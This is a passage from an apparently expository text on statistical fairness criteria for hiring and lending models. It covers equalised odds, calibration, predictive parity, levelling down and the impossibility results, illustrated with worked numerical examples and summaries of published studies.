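With the same threshold for everyone, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equality of opportunity removed it and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as parity did. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predicted default best among white people, but the lender could not use that extra accuracy and had to treat every group as if its defaults were as hard to predict as those in the least predictable group. This also made loans slightly harder to get for people in all four groups who would have repaid.

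These percentages depend on the outcome the researchers chose, which was default on any account. This is far more common than default on a new loan (about 2% at the usual cut-off), and they chose it partly because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly. The ordering is more informative for an employer than the exact figures.

### The data it needs

Building the correction requires totals from past cases for each combination of score, outcome and group, but not the individual features. Applying it requires knowing each new applicant's group, because the threshold depends on it. Whether an employer may lawfully use different thresholds for different groups is a separate question.

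Outcomes are the hardest of these to get, since an employer sees them only for people it hired. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied what happens when a firm corrects for unfairness using only those people's records. Suppose past managers hired people from group A who scored 2 or more, but required a 3 from group B. The firm now considers a threshold of 4 for both groups and tests it on its qualified employees. The threshold passes 300 of 475 from group A (63%) and 120 of 180 from group B (67%), so it seems to treat the groups about equally. Among all qualified applicants, however, it passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The firm's records omit the qualified group B applicants who were turned away for scoring below 3, so the firm can't count them among the people the new threshold would reject.

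Kallus and Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, the unfairness left after such a correction falls on the same group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the corrected threshold for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with complete data. Giving more weight to past cases that resemble the people who were turned away can correct much of this unfairness. An employer that keeps rejected résumés could try this method, but it fails if managers based their decisions on information missing from the records.

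### When the label is biased

Even complete records don't help if their errors differ between groups. In the earlier label bias example, the records wrongly mark 200 of group B's 500 qualified applicants as poor performers. Measured against these records, the pool's rule satisfies equalised odds, but it selects qualified people from group B at a rate 24 percentage points below group A's.

If a model that predicts the records perfectly replaces that rule, it satisfies equalised odds exactly, with rates of 100% and 0% in both groups. But it selects all 500 qualified people in group A and only 300 of the 500 (60%) in group B. The model predicts the label better than the rule did, yet the real gap grows from 24 points to 40 while the measured gap stays at zero. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, which is the metric's main advantage over demographic parity but a serious weakness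 here. Comparing selection rates would at least have shown a ratio of 0.60, which would have been a reason to check the records.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be unreliable or biased and ask people who know the field to scrutinise it. They present their criteria as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness. They also construct two intuitively different situations that no test using only scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, see no easy solution to label bias. They note that people who build risk scores for courts often predict arrests for violent crimes, which they believe depend less on biased policing than arrests for minor drug offences do. An employer could similarly choose sales figures over a supervisor's ratings, although a supervisor who decides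 which staff get the best customers can bias sales figures too.

### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a more basic objection that applies even when every label is correct. Suppose the employer knows each applicant's true chance of being qualified, given the available features, and that this chance is either 60% or 20%. In group A, 750 people have the higher chance and 250 the lower. In group B, the numbers are reversed. The base rates are 50% and 30%, as before. The employer selects everyone whose chance is above one half, regardless of group.

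In group A, the selection rule picks 750 people, including 450 of the 500 who are qualified, so the true positive rate is 90%. In group B, it picks 250 people, including 150 of the 300 who are qualified, so the rate is 50%. The false positive rates are 60% and 14%. Both rates differ between the groups even though two applicants with the same chance of being qualified always get the same decision.

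This problem is called infra-marginality. On this view, discrimination occurs at the margin, when an employer demands a higher chance of success from one group than from another. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on how chances of success are distributed within each group as well as on the standard applied. A gap in error rates could come from a double standard, different distributions, or both.

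Equalising the rates then requires a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with the Broward County records, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose that detention is worthwhile above a 25% risk. The best way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper reverses the groups when it gives these figures, but its argument only works in this order.) Both groups could be worse off, because white defendants would be detained too readily and, if violence mostly harms people in the offender's own community, Black communities would suffer from the release of dangerous defendants.

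That last step is weaker in hiring. An unqualified employee mainly harms the employer and coworkers, not other members of the employee's group, and when places are limited, a stricter standard for one group creates openings for another.

A reply to the objection as a whole is that the "true chance" of 20% reflects what the employer measured as much as the applicants themselves. In the example, the employer rejects 150 qualified people in group B because its features don't distinguish them from less suitable applicants. A better assessment might have given many of them a much higher figure. The two sides can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about who should bear this uncertainty. Hardt and colleagues would place it on the employer, whereas a single threshold leaves it with the applicants.

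Corbett-Davies and Goel give good reason to doubt that equal error rates encourage better predictions. A standard measure of how well a score ranks people (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate among Black defendants did not reflect worse information. When the researchers blurred the scores of Black defendants, that group's false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate once the measure had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. A decision maker could therefore meet a requirement that covers only false positives by discarding information. Equalised odds gives some protection against this, because blurring also lowered the share of actual reoffenders who scored above the threshold.

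### Levelling down

Requiring two rates to be equal does not determine how high they should be. An employer that rejects everyone satisfies equalised odds. In less extreme cases, whoever makes the correction usually picks the level that reduces accuracy least, which may mean lowering the better-treated group's rate. In the worked example, equality of opportunity produced the fewest mistakes, 500, when both groups' rates were 60%. Compared with a single threshold, 100 qualified people in group A lost their places and nobody in group B gained one.

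*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, a term from an old objection to egalitarianism in moral philosophy. The objection is that if only equality mattered, making everyone equally badly off would count as an improvement. Most egalitarians answer that they also value welfare, but a program that maximises accuracy subject to equal rates does not take welfare into account. It changes the least certain decisions in both groups, because changing those reduces accuracy the least.

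Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed because the worse-treated group's rate rose and the better-treated group's rate fell. The gain may have justified some of the loss, but fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap, so a reader can't tell how much of the change came from each group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum true positive rate of 80%, the employer in the example would keep group A's threshold at 3 and lower group B's to 2. It would make 540 mistakes instead of 500, but it would select 60 more qualified people from group B than under the single threshold, and no qualified person in group A would lose a place.

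*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) is the largest recent measurement of the problem. It uses US census survey data to predict income, employment, public health coverage and whether someone has moved house. Tomar compared an ordinary model with four ways of making it fairer, including equalised-odds thresholds. For each of the four tasks, Tomar split the data into training and test sets in 28 different ways and ran each split five times with different random seeds. The audit measured results by race, by sex and by the two combined.

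The threshold correction narrowed the equalised-odds gap between race-by-sex groups by 8.7 points on average. It also lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points, with losses ranging from 9.2 points for employment to 22.8 for moving house. Accuracy in the worst-off race-by-sex group also fell by 13.3 points. Tomar concludes that the correction made the model worse for the population in general rather than moving harm onto one subgroup.

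The 13.3 figure overstates the damage because the correction maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right, while the other models maximised plain accuracy. On the balanced measure, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off group. The averages also include runs in which Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the correction.

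Random variation accounts for some of the other alarming results. In 94.2% of the cases where the correction improved a gap by race or by sex, something got worse for the combined groups. The same comparison between two runs of the ordinary model, differing only in their random seed and the data it sampled, gave 55.0%. Only 1.7% of the correction's improvements kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's. Among those, something got worse for the combined groups in 61.7% of cases, with a margin of error that included 55.0%. An auditor who refused to lose more than a point of accuracy would seldom have chosen this correction, and in the few acceptable cases Tomar could not distinguish the harm to subgroups from noise.

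The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested group-specific thresholds in four settings where a program could help only a limited number of cases: mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San José, support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for 1,000 school projects seeking donations. Before the correction, true positive rates in one group were between 50% and 250% higher than in the other. Equalising them changed the share of correct selections by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

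The two studies used different fairness constraints. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only true positive rates, mostly between two groups, and kept the number of selections fixed. Under those conditions, the correction swaps people near the threshold, whose chances are probably similar, so it loses few correct selections. Shortlisting 20 people from 200 applicants is closer to that setup than to Tomar's census tasks. However, outcomes are easier to observe in the jail setting than in hiring, because a county can find out who went to jail whether or not the program contacted them.

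## Calibration, and why it conflicts with equal error rates

Error rates measure how often qualified applicants are rejected and unqualified applicants are selected. An employer reading a new application doesn't yet know whether the applicant is qualified, so it uses the score to estimate how likely they are to do the job well. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in group A and a 50% chance in group B, the employer can't interpret the score without also knowing the applicant's group.

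A score $S$ is *calibrated within groups* if, among applicants with score $s$, a fraction $s$ is qualified, in every group:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = b) = s.$$

Chouldechova uses a weaker definition, under which the two probabilities must equal each other but need not equal $s$. A score of 7 out of 10 can then mean a 60% chance of being qualified, as long as it means 60% in both groups. The difference matters little in practice, because an employer can calibrate such a score by replacing each value with the share of past applicants with that score who were qualified.

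Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that an uncalibrated score gives decision makers an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. The COMPAS risk score is close to calibrated by race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended. But COMPAS is not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. They also report that, anecdotally, some judges treat the same score differently by sex, mentally discounting it for women.

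Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without special effort. If the features reveal an applicant's group, the true chance of being qualified given those features is calibrated within groups, and training moves the model's score towards that chance. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error is often calibrated by group as well. COMPAS scores were not calibrated by sex because they did not take sex into account, and women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

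Like error rates, calibration depends on the label. If supervisors underrate people in group B and a score is calibrated to their ratings, a group B candidate with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of a good rating but a higher chance of doing good work.

### Calibration and predictive parity

Calibration is a property of scores. The corresponding property of decisions is *predictive parity*, which requires the share of selected applicants who are qualified to be the same in every group:

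$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat Y = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid \hat Y = 1, A = b).$$

An employer wants calibration for much the same reason. If it holds, a manager who receives a shortlist has no statistical grounds for trusting candidates from one group less than those from another.

A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a model gives the 2,000 people in the hypothetical pool one of three scores:

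| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: qualified | Group B: applicants | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 600 | 60 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

The score is calibrated because, in both groups, 90% of the people who score 0.9 are qualified, as are 50% of those who score 0.5 and 10% of those who score 0.1. If the employer selects everyone who scores at least 0.5, it takes 600 people from group A, of whom 460 (77%) are qualified, and 400 from group B, of whom 240 (60%) are. These shares differ because most of the people selected from group A scored 0.9, while most of those from group B scored 0.5. If the employer selected only people who scored 0.9, 90% of those selected from each group would be qualified.

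In the October 2016 version of her paper, Chouldechova mistakenly wrote that calibration implies equal shares after an employer or a court applies a threshold. She corrected this in the February 2017 version.

Predictive parity is also much easier for an employer to check, because it concerns only the people the employer selected. To check calibration at a low score such as 0.1, the employer would have to know how applicants it rejected would have performed.

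### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Suppose the employer keeps the scores in the table for group A but gives everyone in group B a 0.3. The new score is calibrated, because 30% of group B is qualified. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer selects 600 people from group A and nobody from group B. It rejects the 100 people in group B who would have scored 0.9 on a proper assessment, yet it can truthfully report that its score is calibrated and that it applies the same threshold to everyone.

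Corbett-Davies and colleagues constructed an example of this kind for courts. A decision maker who wants to release every white defendant detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The score sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every white defendant 20%, so only Black defendants exceed the threshold. Discarding information about a group moves its members' scores towards the group's average. This helped white defendants because their average was below the threshold and a low score was desirable. In hiring, where a high score is desirable, it harms a group whose average is below the threshold and helps one whose average is above it. If the employer had places for everyone in the pool scoring above 0.25, it would have selected all of group B.

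A calibrated score can be used to discriminate even if it ignores group labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, the score is calibrated by race. But if Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them. It also loses money by turning away people who would have repaid, which suggests that it has a motive other than profit. An employer might produce the same pattern by accident if it uses an assessment that is informative about people with conventional careers but much less so about anyone else.

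An auditor who has only scores, outcomes and group membership cannot tell whether a score was made coarse deliberately or is coarse because the data was poor. The auditor also has to look at which features the model uses and test whether other available information would separate the strong candidates from the weak ones in the group that does badly.

Adding more statistical tests does not settle the question either. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the distribution of features differs between two groups, a model can pass any finite list of such tests and still fail another. The failed test might concern a difference that has nothing to do with fairness, but the result means that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair.

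### The conflict for decisions

The conflict with equal error rates is simplest when both conditions apply to yes-or-no decisions. Write $v$ for the share of selected applicants who are qualified. Among the people selected from a group, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is $(1-v)/v$. The same ratio is also $\text{FPR}\,(1-p)$ divided by $\text{TPR}\cdot p$, because those are the shares of the group who are unqualified and selected, and qualified and selected. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

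$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot \text{TPR}.$$

If $v$ and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, only $p/(1-p)$, the odds that an applicant is qualified, can differ on the right side. So when base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as these odds.

Suppose that, in each group in the pool, the employer wants 80% of the people it selects to be qualified and wants to select 80% of the qualified people. For group A, the odds of being qualified are 1, so the false positive rate is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$. For group B, the odds are 3/7, so the false positive rate is 8.6%. The employer selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from group A, and 240 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.60.

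The employer can't fix this by selecting more unqualified people from group B. With $v$ held at 80%, a false positive rate of 20% in group B would require a true positive rate of 187%. The highest possible false positive rate in the group is 10.7%, reached when the employer selects every qualified person in it.

The two groups in this example do have the same true positive rate and the same share of selected people who are qualified. The number selected divided by the number qualified is also 1 in both groups, which meets Thorndike's standard. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, notes that these three quantities can be equal together, at the expense of others. Equality of opportunity is therefore compatible with predictive parity, and the contradiction arises when false positive rates must also be equal.

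However, an employer may not be able to reach compatible numbers with the data it has. Selecting 80% of qualified people in group B but only 8.6% of unqualified ones requires a score that is quite accurate for that group. The less informative score used earlier to illustrate equalised odds had a true positive rate of only 40% in group B when its false positive rate was 10%.

With a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the lower base rate will usually have lower selection rates among both its qualified and its unqualified members. In the table of three scores, a threshold of 0.5 selects 92% of qualified people in group A and 80% in group B, along with 28% of unqualified people in group A and 23% in group B. In court, a larger share of people who would not reoffend get a high-risk score in the group with the higher base rate, which was ProPublica's complaint. In hiring, the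 pattern harms qualified applicants in the group with the lower base rate.

When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalised odds can hold together only if the rule selects no unqualified people, or no qualified ones. The first case is the useful one. An employer that selects half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else has true positive rates of 50%, false positive rates of zero and $v = 100\%$ in both groups, even though it overlooks 400 qualified people. But a third of the people it rejects from group A are qualified (250 of 750), compared with 18% in group B (150 of 850). Any condition that also covers rejected applicants, as calibration does, rules this case out.

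### The conflict for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores without a threshold. They combined calibration within groups with two other conditions. Unqualified people must have the same average score, $x$, in both groups, and qualified people must have the same average score, $y$, in both groups. If every score is either 1 for a selection or 0 for a rejection, $x$ is the false positive rate and $y$ is the true positive rate, so these two conditions extend equalised odds to scores of any kind.

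The first step of the proof is to show that if a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate $p$. If 400 people in group A scored 0.9, their scores add up to 360, and calibration means that 360 of them are qualified. The two numbers also match among the people who scored 0.5 and 0.1. The scores of everyone in the group therefore add up to the number of qualified people in it, and dividing both by the size of the group gives the average score and $p$.

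The average is also made up of the unqualified people's scores and the qualified people's scores, in proportion to their numbers:

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

In group A the odds are 1, so $x = 1 - y$. In group B they are 3/7, so $x = \tfrac{3}{7}(1-y)$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, both equations hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

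In group A, the score in the table averages 0.244 among unqualified people and 0.756 among qualified people. In group B, the averages are 0.197 and 0.540. Each pair satisfies its group's equation, and the only calibrated score that could make the pairs equal is one that predicts qualification perfectly.

The two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Perfect prediction requires features that leave no doubt about who is qualified, which nobody has in hiring. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conditions can both hold, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose group B also had 500 qualified people, but its features didn't help identify them. A calibrated score would have to be 0.5 for everyone in the group, so qualified people would average 0.5 in group B and 0.756 in group A.

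The conflict remains under a weaker definition of calibration, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of being qualified in both groups. Smola and Smola prove that if such scores are also distributed the same way in both groups among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people, the scores must identify perfectly who is qualified.

Near misses obey a similar rule. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. For an exactly calibrated score, the two equations give a simple bound. If neither average differs between the groups by more than $\varepsilon$, then in each group

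$$y - x \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{|p_A - p_B|}.$$

With base rates of 50% and 30% and a tolerance of 0.02, qualified people would have to score at least 0.9 higher on average than unqualified people. In the table, the difference is 0.51 in group A and 0.34 in group B.

### Where demographic parity fits in

Demographic parity for a score requires every group to have the same distribution of scores, so that any threshold selects an equal share of each group. A calibrated score cannot meet this condition when base rates differ, because each group's average score equals its base rate. Even a perfect score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Giving everyone the same score can't be calibrated for both groups, because no single number equals both base rates.

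For yes-or-no decisions, it matters whether the condition covers the people the employer rejects. Let $r$ be the selection rate and $w$ the share of *rejected* applicants who are qualified. In each group,

$$p = r\,v + (1-r)\,w.$$

If $r$, $v$ and $w$ are all the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. But predictive parity requires only $v$ to be equal, so it can hold alongside demographic parity. An employer with 200 places that hires 100 qualified people from each group satisfies both, although 44% of the people it rejects from group A are qualified, compared with 22% from group B.

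The earlier formula for the gap in selection rates, $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(p_A - p_B)$, shows why demographic parity and equalised odds conflict. If base rates differ, the gap is zero only when qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones, as in a lottery or when the employer selects everyone or nobody. The equivalent for scores is one that carries no information about who is qualified. Kleinberg and colleagues omit this exception when they discuss parity, but Smola and Smola include it.

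Equality of opportunity avoids this conflict too, because it places no condition on false positives. An employer that selects 80% of the qualified people in each group can also select 50% of each group overall, if it accepts 37% of the unqualified people in group B and 20% of those in group A. Demographic parity therefore requires a higher false positive rate in group B than in group A, whereas predictive parity required a lower one, 8.6%. An employer that equalises true positive rates can add either demographic parity or predictive parity, but not both, unless the base rates are equal or the true positive rate is zero.

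The conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds also depends on there being only two performance outcomes. Suppose there are three levels of performance, and a rule selects 20% of people at the lowest level, 50% at the middle and 80% at the top, whichever group they belong to. If everyone in one group is at the middle level and the other group is split evenly between the top and the bottom, the rule selects half of each group and so meets both criteria.

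### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

As a compromise, an employer might keep calibration and equalise only the type of error it cares about most. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) analysed this option in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They measured error rates by average scores, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so the error rate for qualified people is 1 minus their average score.

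If an employer already has the best calibrated score it can get for each group, it can't improve the scores of the worse-served group, so the only way to equalise the error is to make the other group's scores worse. One method picks some members of the better-served group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the same base rate as the whole group.

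For the score in the table, qualified people average 0.756 in group A and 0.540 in group B. To bring group A's average down to 0.540, the employer has to replace the scores of 84% of group A with 0.5. This raises the average score of *unqualified* people in group A from 0.244 to 0.460, while group B's stays at 0.197, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.047 to 0.263. This is unavoidable because choosing one average determines the other, through the equation $x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$.

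Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method can achieve the equality with fewer errors. Another method might avoid the random choice, but it would still make the group's scores less informative by the same amount. They also proved that equalising any other combination of the two error rates as well requires perfect prediction.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal treatment once the employer applies a threshold. If the employer selects only people who score above 0.5, it picks 72% of the qualified people in group A and 30% of those in group B using the original scores. After the correction, it picks about 11% in group A and still 30% in group B, so group A is now at a disadvantage. If the employer also selects people who score exactly 0.5, the correction raises group A's rate from 92% to 99%, while group B's stays at 80%.

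Sometimes the equalisation isn't possible. The least informative calibrated score for group B gives everyone 0.3, so unqualified people in that group can't average more than 0.3. If group A's score were poor enough for its unqualified members to average 0.35, no calibrated score for group B could match that average.

Pleiss and colleagues found both problems in real data. When they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and equalised the error for high earners between women and men, the gap in error for low earners grew. With COMPAS, they could not equalise the false positive error between Black and white defendants, because even giving every white defendant the same score would not have raised the error for that group enough. A third test, on heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, required little change because they equalised a weighted sum of the two errors that was already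 almost the same in both groups. They advise that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to partly satisfy both, and that the most useful change is to improve predictions for the group that fares worse.

### What the proofs do and do not rule out

The proofs hold however the scores are produced. A model may use applicants' groups or ignore them, and it may assign scores partly at random. The scorer may also be a person, as Kleinberg and colleagues and Miconi both stress. If a recruiter's judgement that someone is "80% likely to work out" is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the base rates differ, then her average scores for qualified people, for unqualified people or for both will differ between the groups. An employer therefore can't avoid the conflict by replacing the software with a committee, and one of these disparities in a model is not necessarily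 a fault peculiar to that model.

The proofs allow a calibrated *score* to lead to *decisions* with equal error rates. Under the pool's original rule, which has equal error rates, 80% of the people selected from group A and 63% of those selected from group B are qualified. Among the people it rejects, 20% in group A and 10% in group B are qualified. Suppose a model gives each person the matching percentage as a score, so that people in group A score 0.80 or 0.20 and people in group B score 0.63 or 0.10. The score is calibrated, apart from rounding, and an employer that selects everyone above 0.5 satisfies equalised odds with a single threshold. Neither theorem is violated, because predictive parity fails, at 80% against 63%, and so does the equality of average scores.

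*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies this route in general. It finds that a calibrated score can be designed so that a rational decision maker, who has no reason to consider group membership, makes decisions with equal error rates. However, these decisions will generally differ from those the most accurate predictions would support. The employer also has to accept the design, since using a different threshold could make the error rates unequal.

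Corbett-Davies and Goel are more sceptical, arguing that the theorems mainly show incompatibilities among flawed criteria and do not establish a deeper limit on fair prediction. This reading is reasonable if error rates are a poor measure of fairness, as their argument about people far from the threshold suggests. Someone who thinks that qualified applicants deserve equal chances will still see the incompatibility as a real loss.

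The base rates in the proofs are those of whatever label the employer uses. In the earlier example of label bias, both groups have a true base rate of 50%, so the conflict exists only for the recorded label. A score could in principle meet every condition with respect to actual performance, but the employer couldn't verify this from its records.

The proofs also do not excuse every disparity, and Miconi warns against using the incompatibility to excuse obvious injustice. Suppose 80% of the people an employer selects from each group are qualified, but it selects 80% of the qualified people in group A and only 50% of those in group B. The identity also allows for selecting 80% of the qualified people in both groups, with a false positive rate of 8.6% in group B, so different base rates do not make the 30-point gap inevitable. To defend the gap as unavoidable, the employer would have to show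 that no score it could reasonably obtain does better for group B, which depends on the quality of its data and assessments.

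## How much room the conflict leaves, and which criterion matters

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, either the error rates or the meaning of a score must differ between groups. The proofs don't establish how large that difference has to be, or whether an employer should care more about one kind of difference than the other.

### A fixed total

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an equation for the size of the conflict. It applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that a fraction $s$ of all applicants with score $s$ is qualified, although the fraction may differ between groups. The equation adds up three kinds of gap, each group A's figure minus group B's: the average score among qualified people ($y_A - y_B$), the average score among unqualified people ($x_A - x_B$), and the share of applicants at each score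 who are qualified ($q_{A,s} - q_{B,s}$).

$$w_1(y_A-y_B)+w_0(x_A-x_B)+\sum_s w_s(q_{A,s}-q_{B,s}) = \text{MSE}\times\big[P(A=a\mid Y=1)-P(A=a\mid Y=0)\big]$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between an applicant's score and the true outcome (1 or 0). The bracket is group A's share of the qualified applicants minus its share of the unqualified ones. In the hypothetical pool, group A supplies 500 of the 800 qualified people (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 unqualified people (41.7%), so the bracket is 0.208. An MSE of 0.15 therefore leaves a total of 0.031 to distribute among the gaps, and an MSE of 0.10 leaves 0.021. For comparison, scoring everyone at the pool's base rate of 0.4 gives an MSE of 0.24 and a total of 0.050.

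Each weight $w$ is the share of all applicants who fall in a category, multiplied by group A's share of that category and by group B's. For qualified people this is 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.094, and for unqualified people it is 0.146. Because the weights are small, the groups' average scores can differ widely even when the weighted total is small. If the total is 0.021 and the employer confines the difference to qualified people, those in group A will score 0.22 higher on average than those in group B. If the employer instead equalises the groups' average scores in both categories, applicants from different groups with the same score will differ in their chance of being qualified by a weighted average of at least 8 percentage points.

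The calibrated score with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an error of 0.13 and a total of 0.027. A given score means the same thing in both groups, so the whole total comes from differences between the groups' average scores. The difference among qualified people (0.756 against 0.540) accounts for 0.020, and the difference among unqualified people (0.244 against 0.197) accounts for 0.007. The pool's original yes-or-no rule has equal error rates in both groups, so its total of 0.032 comes entirely from differences in what a decision implies about the applicant.

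The equation comes from splitting up the covariance between being qualified and belonging to group A, which is 0.05 in the pool. The part among people with the same score is the miscalibration term. The rest is the covariance between score and group. Part of this second covariance exists among people with the same outcome, which gives the two terms for average scores. The remainder arises only because qualified people score higher and a larger share of group A is qualified. It equals 0.05 multiplied by the difference between the average scores of all qualified and all unqualified people, which is 0.458 for the three-value score. The gaps therefore add up to 0.05 × (1 − 0.458) = 0.027. For a score that is calibrated overall, 1 minus that difference equals the error divided by 0.24, the variance of the outcome. The 0.208 in the bracket is 0.05/0.24.

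A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move the total from one gap to another, and a correction that lowers accuracy increases the total. Replacing randomly chosen scores in group A with the group's base rate, as Pleiss and colleagues proposed, equalises the groups' average scores among qualified people. It also raises the error from 0.13 to 0.184 and the total from 0.027 to 0.038, and the entire gap is now among unqualified people.

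Better prediction shrinks the total but can widen an individual gap, because the terms have signs and a gap that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B. Suppose the employer learns exactly who is qualified in group A and nothing new about group B. The error falls to 0.069 and the total roughly halves, to 0.014. The gap in average score among qualified people more than doubles, from 0.22 to 0.46, but a gap of 0.20 in the other direction among unqualified people offsets much of it. Elzayn and Goldin conclude from the smaller total that accuracy and fairness are complements, but more accuracy helps reliably only if the employer gains it for the group it predicts badly.

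Elzayn and Goldin checked the equation on four public datasets: COMPAS, census incomes, German loan applicants and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained four kinds of model on each, adding features step by step. The measured totals closely followed the predicted ones, as expected, since the equation holds by algebra. Their tests of ready-made fairness methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are more informative. Methods that narrowed one gap tended to widen another. They also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total. When the researchers penalised only the gap among people with a positive outcome, the other gap also narrowed in some datasets, and on COMPAS it moved so far that it changed direction.

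The conflict can disappear if the outcome has more than two levels, as a performance rating does. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.75 for people in the top half and 0.25 for people in the bottom half. One group makes up 90% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half, but within each half the two groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The score predicts the right average for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score, even though the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. This requires the groups to differ only in how many of their members are in each half. The conflict returns if one group's share rises steadily with the outcome and average scores never differ by more than the outcomes do.

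### What small tolerances allow

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false negative rate, false positive rate and predictive value (the share of selected people who are qualified) that are arithmetically possible when each may differ slightly between groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, many combinations are possible as long as the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points. More are possible when base rates are near 50% and when most of the people selected are qualified.

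The pool's base rates differ by exactly 20 points, and an employer with 500 places can just manage it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 240 | 150 |
| Unqualified, selected | 60 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 48% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 7% |
| Share of selected who are qualified | 80% | 75% |
| Share of rejected who are qualified | 37% | 19% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |

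Each of the three measures is within 5 points. The impact ratio is 0.67, so the employer still fails the four-fifths rule, which is not one of the three.

A tolerance in percentage points is lenient when rates are low. Bell and colleagues note that it would pass false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, although the second is twenty times the first. They therefore required each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times a reference group's in their tests on real data. The employer in the table fails this test because group B's false positive rate is 0.6 times group A's. But a ratio test allows large gaps when rates are high. The pool's original rule has predictive values of 80% and 63%, a gap of 17 points, yet their ratio is about 0.79, just below the 0.8 minimum.

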